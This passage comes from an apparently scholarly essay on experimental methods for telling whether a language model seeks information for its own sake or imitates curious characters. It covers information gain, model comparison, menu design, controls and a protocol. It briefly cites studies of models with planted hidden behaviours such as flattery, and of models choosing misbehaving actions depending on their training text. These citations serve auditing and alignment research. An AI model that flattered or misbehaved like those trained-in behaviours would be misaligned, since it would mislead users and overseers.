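The first four define curiosity within a given subject, and the fifth extends it to agents that find their own questions. An agent studying a new material is only sampling if it generates varied ideas and tests them in any order. To investigate, it would have to predict the result of each possible experiment under competing hypotheses, run the most informative one, and use the result to choose the next.

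Their conclusion that current agents sample rather than investigate rests mostly on systems whose designs they could examine. Voyager, for example, stores programs that worked and retrieves them for similar tasks, but does not choose actions based on what it might learn. They cite WorldLLM as an exception because it meets the first four conditions without changing the language model's weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation and seeks outcomes that the hypotheses predict badly.

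They are more cautious about computation hidden inside a network, where they write that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". That is different from showing that the system isn't curious. This concession covers the most important case here, a language model that reads a list and opens a box. It also means their general verdict on current agents is too strong, because an agent built around a language model could contain a search for information that isn't visible in its outer design.

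Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, since a model's predictions improve as the conversation grows. They argue that by itself it fails the third, because a task or the text so far determines the action, and the fourth, because the improvement is lost when the text is gone. But finding out whether expected learning influences a particular model's choices requires testing that model, and a general description of in-context learning isn't enough. The fourth condition also seems too strict for a drive, since a person with severe amnesia might examine a strange box with great interest and remember nothing the next day.

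A softmax weight on information gain is mainly relevant to the third condition. Even for that condition, it shows only that choices vary with expected information, not that the model computed how much it would learn and used that to choose.

### Imitation may require the same computation

As the opening section suggested, to predict a curious person's choice, a model may have to work out what that person would learn from each option. Imitation and curiosity may therefore overlap, though the discussion so far has treated them as competing explanations.

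*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a precedent in which researchers gave language models sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that the models could predict what came next. The models had never seen a board, but their internal activity contained information about its current state. Training on prediction had apparently produced a representation of the board, because its state helps to predict the moves. Training could similarly produce a representation of information gain, because it helps to predict what a curious person will open.

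Orseau and colleagues give a formal reason why the two descriptions can overlap. If computing time doesn't matter, a device can contain a program that works out what an agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the length of that program. A base model that calculates what a curious character would choose is such a device.

However, a model may predict curious people well enough without calculating information gain. Stories contain many mysterious boxes, but readers can rarely calculate how much information opening one would provide. A model could learn from these stories that characters open whatever the text calls unknown or forbidden. Take one coin whose chance of heads is 0.1 or 0.9, and another whose chance is 0.4 or 0.6. Such a model would treat them alike because both are unknown, yet one toss yields 0.531 bits about the first coin's bias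 and only 0.029 bits about the second's. People might not notice the difference either, and a model could then imitate them well without calculating it. The computation needed for imitation therefore depends on how carefully the people in the training data chose.

Even a model that calculates information gain may not seek it. A novelist can work out which drawer a detective would search without wanting to know what is in it, and can use the same insight to make a bored character walk past it. A language model could likewise use information gain to predict what an eager explorer would do and what someone who would rather leave the boxes shut would do.

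Imitation and a drive would still differ in whether the network represents information gain at all. Researchers usually look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's activity. Friedman and Duede warn that a probe can succeed by detecting something else that tends to occur with the property. A probe for information gain might instead detect "what a curious person would like". Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. But their classifier used the weights of many separate networks, so the result is weak evidence about whether a probe can find information gain in one network's activity as it reads a menu.

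The representation also has to cause the choice, which only an intervention can show. In Little Alchemy 2, Llama's internal activity reflected which elements were useful, but its choices barely did.

The hardest question is whether the model itself seeks the information or only plays a character who does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that having beliefs and desires involves both internal representations and dispositions to act. A model that opened informative boxes only when the text called for a curious character would have a disposition tied to that character. The case that the tendency belonged to the model would be stronger if the model kept opening them while playing different characters, or when the story gave it a reason to stop.

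Post-training can make the assistant's curiosity harder to distinguish from the model's. If a language model almost always plays the same assistant, and information gain causes that assistant's choices across many situations, the two may have the same effects. An interpretationist would then see no reason to deny that the model has a drive. Someone who thinks a drive requires the model to want information apart from the role it plays would still disagree, and observing more of the same assistant's choices would not resolve the disagreement.

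### What a win, a tie and a loss license

The drive-based model fits better if adding information gain to the imitation predictor improves predictions on new choices and the weight on information gain is positive. The experimenter may then conclude that the subject chooses informative options more often than the predictor built from human text would predict. This is evidence for a drive, because a drive stronger than ordinary human curiosity would produce that pattern, but instructions, hidden rewards or a badly made predictor could also produce it.

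The second subject in the fitting example combined imitation with additional information seeking, and the BICs gave odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the combined model over imitation alone. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the curiosity term belongs in the model is 78 per cent. If only one in five such effects comes from a drive, the probability of a drive is about 16 per cent, and fitting more choices from the same menu could not raise it above 20 per cent. To go higher, the experimenter has to rule out other causes of the effect.

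A tie means that adding the curiosity term makes no detectable difference once the model includes imitation. The experimenter can say that these choices give no reason to add the term. But a drive that matched human curiosity would also produce a tie, as would an imitator that calculates information gain to predict people.

BIC also limits how strongly a tie can count against curiosity. When the models differ only in that one has an extra weight, the odds against that weight can't exceed the square root of the number of choices. With 100 choices the limit is 10 to 1, and the first subject's odds were about 6 to 1. Even 10 to 1 would not be the odds against a drive, because these odds concern whether the term is needed for prediction.

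The drive-based model loses if information gain predicts clearly worse than imitation and the weight on information gain in the combined model is zero or negative, despite enough data to detect a positive one. The experimenter may then reject the claim that the subject seeks information, as scored, more than human text would suggest. A clearly negative weight supports the stronger claim that the subject seeks information less than that text would suggest.

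If a curiosity model loses the comparison, the subject may still have a drive for something else, such as control, or a drive for information that it is bad at finding, as Akke and colleagues suggested for their laboratory agents. These explanations become less persuasive if the model loses across many menus, the scores are based on the subject's own beliefs, and separate evidence shows that the subject can recognise an informative option. A hypothesis that doesn't improve predictions in any of those cases has little support left.

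## Choosing data that separate a drive from imitation

On the original four-box menu, the information-gain and imitation models both predict a preference for box A, so each new conversation adds little evidence for one over the other. An experimenter can run many fewer conversations by looking for menus on which the two models predict different choices.

### How much two models disagree

Suppose information gain produces the choices. Its average advantage over imitation is then:

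expected difference per choice = sum over options of P(option under information gain) × ln(P(option under information gain) ÷ P(option under imitation))

This is the expected difference in log-likelihood, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Starting from even odds, the number of choices needed to reach 20 to 1 is roughly ln 20, or 3.0, divided by this difference.

Suppose the experimenter keeps the contents of the boxes the same but puts A's coin in an envelope marked "stock list" and wraps the other three boxes as presents. Information gain still gives A a probability of 0.49, while the base model now gives it 0.10.

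| | Information gain (weight 2) | Imitation, original menu | Imitation, new menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Expected difference per choice | | 0.028 | 0.49 |
| Choices for odds of 20 to 1 | | 108 | 6 or 7 |

These figures are averages, so with seven choices from the new menu, the odds would reach 20 to 1 only about half the time. For a 90 per cent chance of reaching them, the experimenter would need about 20 choices from the new menu or about 290 from the original.

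A menu that separates two models well may separate others poorly. On the new menu, information gain is harder to distinguish from random choice than from imitation, and distinguishing it from random choice takes about 22 choices. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) addresses this problem by treating each model in turn as the true one and searching for test items that maximise that model's expected advantage over the best alternative. For the boxes, the alternatives should include a position bias and a habit of repeating choices.

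The best menu also depends on whether curiosity is meant to replace imitation or add to it. Suppose a subject imitates but also seeks information, with a weight of 1 in the combined model. On the new menu, it opens A 16 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under pure imitation, and it takes about 180 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the combined model over pure imitation. On the original menu, A rises from 40 to 53 per cent, and about 85 choices are enough. The wrapping that separated the two pure models well makes this test slower, because a small push towards a rarely chosen option is hard to detect. Offering more information solves this. If A held four independent coins of the same kind, all tossed together, it would offer 2.12 bits, and about seven choices would be enough with either set of imitation probabilities.

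There is good evidence that choosing items this way works. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to come across, and compared their answers with the predictions of nine language models. On randomly paired sentences from Reddit, no model did significantly better than another, although the nine ranged from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2. When the researchers instead picked pairs on which two models disagreed, many significant differences appeared. Sentences that a program had altered to increase the disagreement separated the models even further.

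People usually preferred the original sentence to the altered one, even when a strong model rated the altered one at least as probable. The search had found sentences that the models misjudged. A program that searches for menus could likewise select strange wording for which the base model's probabilities are inaccurate. The imitation account would then lose the comparison because of a flaw in one predictor. Asking a few dozen people to choose from the final menus would reveal this problem.

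### Picking each menu after refitting

The most useful menu changes as choices come in, because the fitted weights change. In the adaptive version, the experimenter fits the curiosity models to the choices so far, calculates the expected difference for every menu in a prepared pool, runs the menu with the largest expected difference and fits again. Language models suit this method well because each menu can go into a fresh conversation, so the subject doesn't get tired or notice a pattern in the menus, as a person might.

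*Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) reports that, in a toy problem with two easily separable models, methods that optimised the design had almost identified the true model after one trial, whereas random designs gave uninformative results. Curiosity models overlap more than those two models, so optimising the design will save fewer trials.

*Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) optimised slot-machine games for telling learning models apart. In simulations, the optimised games gave considerably better model recovery than standard ones. Surprisingly, the best games had machines that always or never paid. A player who switches between two machines that always pay can't be doing it for the money, and may be bored or curious. Such games would not separate surprise from information gain, however, because those two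 scores are identical without noise.

Adaptive menus can also give one odd choice too much influence. If imitation gives A a probability of 0.001 and information gain gives it 0.49, a single opening of A produces odds of 490 to 1 in favour of information gain. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a program that proposes experiments to separate competing theories. The paper gives every theory the same softmax rule plus a lapse rate, the chance that a choice is purely random. With a lapse rate of 5 per cent in both models, those odds fall to about 36 to 1.

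Stopping early is safe as long as the rival's prediction for each choice depends only on earlier choices. Then, if imitation produced the choices, the chance that the odds for the rival ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however often the experimenter checks the odds and however earlier choices influenced the menus. Refitting the weight to all the data and then scoring those same data would violate this condition.

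An adaptive experiment doesn't measure how curious a subject is in general, because it concentrates on unusual menus. It can also miss a failure that both models share. Drawing perhaps one menu in five at random from the pool helps with both problems.

### Menus that produce disagreement

Invented names and rules can help separate a drive for information from imitation of familiar stories. An experimenter can rename A's coin a "vosk", which turns red either one time in ten or nine times in ten, and B's a "drell", which turns red half the time. The available information stays the same, but no story describes anyone choosing between a vosk and a drell. If the subject still prefers the vosk and the base model doesn't, information gain is the better account. If the preference disappears but the subject still answers questions about the vosk correctly, the preference probably depended on familiar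 words. The questions are necessary because a subject that can't tell which option is informative will look uninterested, like the players of the nameless alchemy game. Molinaro's and Akke's teams have already tested language models with invented words and stripped-down categories, so the format is practical.

A third explanation is that the subject has learned from text to pick whatever is uncertain, regardless of its name. To test this, the menu can offer two vosks with the same odds as the pair of coins in the previous section. The first has a chance of either 0.1 or 0.9, and the second has a chance of either 0.4 or 0.6. Picking the first would provide far more information, so information gain with a weight of 2 predicts that the subject will pick it 73 per cent of the time. A preference for uncertainty alone predicts 50 per cent. About 27 choices would distinguish the two explanations.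 The subject could still be picking the first vosk because it prefers extreme numbers, and adding a third vosk with a known chance of 0.1 would test for that.

Choices in which convention favours the uninformative option can help separate a drive for information from imitation. The envelope and the presents are one example. Another is a jewelled chest with its contents written on the lid, next to a dented tin that holds the unknown coin. Characters in stories open the chest. If a subject keeps choosing the tin, that is evidence for information gain over imitation, provided that the base model, given the same options, predicts the chest. But post-training rewards assistants for thoroughness, so one might open an envelope marked "stock list" because checking paperwork resembles its usual work. The subject might also recognise a psychology experiment and give the answer that looks clever. Varying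 which dull object holds the coin would help test the first explanation but do little to test the second. Choosing the chest is evidence for imitation, although the subject may want something other than information.

**The same information with a dull or exciting label.** Here the experimenter offers an unknown coin and a fair coin, labels one "mystery" and the other "routine sample", and then swaps the labels. Suppose the effect of information has a weight of 2 and the exciting label adds 1 to the log-odds. The unknown coin's share of the choices would be:

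| What drives the choice | Unknown coin labelled "mystery" | Unknown coin labelled "routine sample" |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 74% | 74% |
| Label only | 73% | 27% |
| Both | 89% | 52% |

An experimenter with only the first column could hardly tell a subject that seeks information from one that likes the word "mystery". The swap shows how much each tendency contributes.

Labels can have very large effects. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three language models a choice among three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points, and changed only the options' names. In some runs the names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". In others they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matched to the payoffs or with the top and bottom names swapped. The table shows the points lost on a version of the task about recommending clothes, scaled so that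 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. A standard exploration algorithm that ignores names scored 0.15.

| Language model | Random strings | Rank names, matched | Rank names, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With swapped names, OLMo chose the worst option throughout, so it never encountered the higher rewards from the others. Qwen3 appeared to explore competently when the options were named with random strings but barely at all when they had rank names, so testing it with only one type of name would have been misleading. Each condition had only ten runs, but the largest gaps are too big to attribute to chance.

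Following the label is sometimes reasonable, though. A field called "Arid Desert", one of the names in the farming version, probably does yield less. The third explanation for a label effect is therefore that the subject treats the label as evidence about what is inside. To rule this out, the prompt should say that someone assigned the labels at random. Austin and colleagues found that a warning about misleading names slightly increased exploration, and that adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot, but a test for a drive should not include that instruction.

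They also found that the models explored more when all the payoffs were negative, even though the gaps between the options were the same. A loss may look like a sign that something better is available, so a menu for measuring curiosity is best without any points.

**Options that are already mastered.** Once the bias of A's coin is clear, surprise predicts choosing B, learning progress predicts A, empowerment predicts D, and information gain predicts no preference, as calculated earlier. With all the weights at 2, learning progress and information gain are the hardest pair to tell apart, taking 22 to 25 choices. Telling empowerment from information gain takes only about three if empowerment is the true model. The prediction for imitation has to come from a base model or from people, because intuition is unreliable here. Stories rarely show characters returning to a puzzle they have solved,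 but the people in the potion game kept returning to potions they had mastered.

If a subject keeps returning to A, learning progress explains the choice better than the other three scores do, but habit or rehearsal would look the same. To tell them apart, the experimenter can supply the record instead of letting the subject create it, give every box the same number of openings, and extend A's record until the improvement is no longer recent. The preference should then fade if it comes from learning progress and persist if it comes from habit. An even spread over the boxes fits both information gain and indifference, so the menu needs a fifth box with a fresh unknown coin, which only a subject that seeks information has a reason to prefer. Choosing D might reflect a liking for new things, unless D has been opened as often as the other boxes.

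### Controls with known answers

Before testing a model whose motives are unknown, the experimenter should try the whole procedure on systems whose training is known, including agents trained on a curiosity reward and models trained only to imitate human transcripts. If the procedure can't distinguish these two groups, its results for Claude or GPT-6 are weak evidence of either curiosity or imitation.

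Akke and colleagues did a limited version of this. Before interpreting the language models' choices of experiments, they fitted the same choice model to six statistical methods. The choice model correctly separated the methods that use uncertainty from those that don't.

Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents that are good candidates for positive controls, since each learned from one known reward. Besides Mastermind and the checkerboard, the researchers used a game in which an agent learns how potions transform stones. When one type of stone gave random results, agents trained on surprise again did worse than random choice, while those trained on learning progress still did well. A sound fitting procedure should distinguish these agents on noisy menus and give an inconclusive result on noiseless ones.

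An agent trained on a reward doesn't necessarily calculate the rewarded quantity. On the checkerboard, the noisy tiles were in the same places in every episode, so an agent could do well by learning which places to avoid. Moving the tiles would show whether it had learned anything more general.

Other controls come from *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), which used a text game about growing plants and animals, with no task and no points. Some of its agents learned from surprise or learning progress, while others followed fixed scripts. One script grew plants for the first third of the run, then small herbivores, then large ones as well. This script would be a good test of whether a fitting procedure mistakes a fixed schedule for learning progress, because it moves to harder things at about the time a learner would. But it moves on after a set number of rounds, whether or not anyone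 has learned anything. If the experimenter slows the learning down and the procedure still attributes the script's choices to learning progress, the procedure is wrong.

Levy and colleagues trained small networks that saw a symbolic description of the game, so success with them may not carry over to a language model. *InfoPO* (2026) trains language agents on an information reward combined with a reward for completing the task. The information reward measures how much feedback changes the agent's next action, which differs from uncertainty about the world. These agents would be a useful control, but a correct fit should recover a mixture of both rewards.

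A control may also fail to learn what its designers intended. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 to copy an algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each option. Some learned from worked examples of the calculation, and others received a reward whenever they matched the algorithm's choice. The rewarded models often scored better than the algorithm on average, but did so by giving up on an option after a few bad results. If an experimenter labelled such a model "uncertainty-seeking" because of its training, and the fitting procedure correctly found that it was not, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the procedure had failed.

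The models trained on worked examples learned by imitation, but they also write out the uncertainty bonus before choosing, so "imitator" and "uncertainty-seeker" are both accurate. For this control, the fitting procedure should produce a positive weight on uncertainty without classifying where the preference came from.

Researchers who look for hidden behaviours in language models have faced the same problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery, so that others could test their detection methods against known answers. They found that success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained in, which suggests using more than one kind of curious control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass,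 a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and more often than an untouched model by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points. Researchers could screen curious controls in a similar way, using menus kept out of the main experiment.

To make the imitators, the experimenter can fine-tune a base model on transcripts of people choosing boxes. The imitation predictor should come from different people, since the test is too easy if an imitator samples from the same predictor used to score it. The experimenter then checks whether the imitators' curiosity weight stays near zero once the fitted model includes imitation. Even if the procedure classifies all 20 imitators correctly, its true error rate for such models could still be as high as 14 per cent.

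The most convincing pair of models would be two copies of the subject's base model, one trained on an information reward and the other on human transcripts. Both would share the subject's reading ability and position biases, which small networks on a grid lack.

### Evidence beyond choices

Fitting the same models at several stages of training shows when a preference appears. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for politeness, fitting a psychological model of how speakers balance honesty against kindness to eight training runs. The runs combined two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions,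 so the study doesn't cover the step from a base model to an assistant.

For curiosity, the experimenter would replace honesty and kindness with information gain and the log of the imitation probability. If the base model serves as the imitation predictor, its curiosity weight is zero by construction, so comparing training stages requires a predictor built from human choices. A curiosity weight already present in the base model probably comes from the pretraining text. One that appears in post-training suggests that the training added something, which might be a drive or a habit of pleasing users who like thorough answers. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so inferring the reward from behaviour can't settle which it is. Developers who know which rewards they used are better placed to tell.

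Changing the training text tests more directly where the preference comes from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. The models then chose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in thousands of scenarios.

| Training text | Misbehaving choices |
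|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs misbehaving | 51% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs behaving well | 9% |

The good example also reduced the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching text, but the effect of the bad example did not generalise. Post-training weakened the differences between the models without removing them, and it reversed one, so that the model trained on more text about misbehaving AIs misbehaved less than the ordinary one. A study of curiosity should therefore test the models before and after post-training.

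The equivalent experiment would vary how often curious characters appear in the training text, and whether they are people or AIs. If the preference for A rises and falls with the amount of such text, the text is one of its causes. This still wouldn't show that the preference is only imitation, because reading about curious people might produce a drive. Such text might also teach a model to recognise what is informative, so each version of the model should answer questions about the coins as well as choose. If the preference stays the same whatever the text, that is a reason to look at post-training. Each full run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, but they got most of the benefit of the good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of training.

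The strongest evidence would come from finding the network's internal signal for information gain and changing it. The signal should track the number of bits on offer while names, labels, positions and past openings vary independently. Raising it for B should make the subject open B more often, and lowering it for A should make the subject prefer A less. A random change of the same size should do neither. The subject must also still read the menu correctly and keep its unrelated preferences, because a change that damages everything, as removing the uncertainty feature did in Little Alchemy 2, gives little evidence about any one preference.

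Altering the signal also allows a test that choices alone can't provide. While the signal is altered, the experimenter asks the subject which box it will open and, separately, which box a curious stranger would open. If only the subject's own choice changes, the signal isn't just a calculation of what curious people do. If both answers change, the subject may be using the same calculation for itself and for others, as an actor might, so the result doesn't distinguish a drive from imitation.

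### Four behavioural tests

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for each of the first four of their conditions for a curious agent. With the boxes, the tests could run as follows:

1. **Predicting the environment.** Before opening a box, the subject states the probability of each outcome, and the experimenter scores the prediction against the result.
2. **Learning from interaction.** The subject sees a set of tosses of A's coin and predicts further ones. Its average loss should fall from 1 bit towards 0.469, while a copy that saw no tosses stays at 1.
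3. **Acting to learn.** Among boxes that are equally useful for any task, the subject prefers the more informative one, and this preference disappears when the experimenter removes the internal signal that is supposed to produce it.
4. **Keeping what it learned.** The experimenter clears the conversation but leaves the subject's notes, and its predictions stay accurate. When the notes go too, the accuracy is lost.

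An imitator with a good memory file could pass the first, second and fourth tests, because they measure learning and not the wish to learn. The third test bears most directly on a drive, especially in its second half. If the subject still prefers A after the information signal is removed, the remaining preference must have another cause, such as the word "unknown". If the preference disappears while the subject can still read the menu and predict the tosses, the signal was a cause of the choice.

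Amayuelas and colleagues present these as tests that work without inspecting a system's internals, but this is true of only three of them. Removing a signal is simple when a designer has added a curiosity reward as a separate part. In an ordinary language model, researchers must first find the signal, which requires access to the network's internals. Outside researchers can therefore run only the first half of the third test on most commercial models.

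An imitator that calculates information gain in order to play a curious character would pass even the full version of the test, so the experimenter should repeat it while the subject plays someone with no interest in boxes. If the preference persists in that role and still disappears when the signal is removed, it would be hard to explain as a performance.

### A protocol

The following plan combines these steps. The experimenter should write it all down, and ideally publish it, before the subject makes its first choice.

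1. **Predictions.** Name the curiosity score under test, the source of the subject's beliefs, and the base model and prompt behind the imitation predictor. Include rival models for position, repetition and wording. Fix the smallest curiosity weight worth detecting, such as 1, and compare imitation with a combined model that has exactly this weight. With the weight fixed, imitation can win as clearly as curiosity can.
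2. **Menus.** Write the whole pool in advance, with names, labels, order and past openings varied independently of information. Offer no points, give no instruction to explore, and state whether the boxes will come up again. Set aside a fifth of the menus for the end.
3. **Controls.** Run curious agents and imitators through the same program. Test the subject only if the controls pass their entry test and the program classifies them correctly, including the cases where the right answer is "undecided".
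4. **Sample size.** Simulate both models on the pool and set a maximum at which the true one reaches odds of 20 to 1 nine times in ten. With four coins in A and an imitation probability of 0.10, this takes about 20 choices if the curiosity weight is 1. Spread the choices over many menus.
5. **Stopping rule.** Stop when the odds reach 20 to 1 in either direction or when the choices reach the maximum, and in the second case report that the result is undecided. With four curiosity scores in the running, require 80 to 1 for any one of them, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 1 in 20.
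6. **Final check.** Score the chosen model once on the menus set aside. If the network is open to inspection, remove the information signal and run the same menus again.
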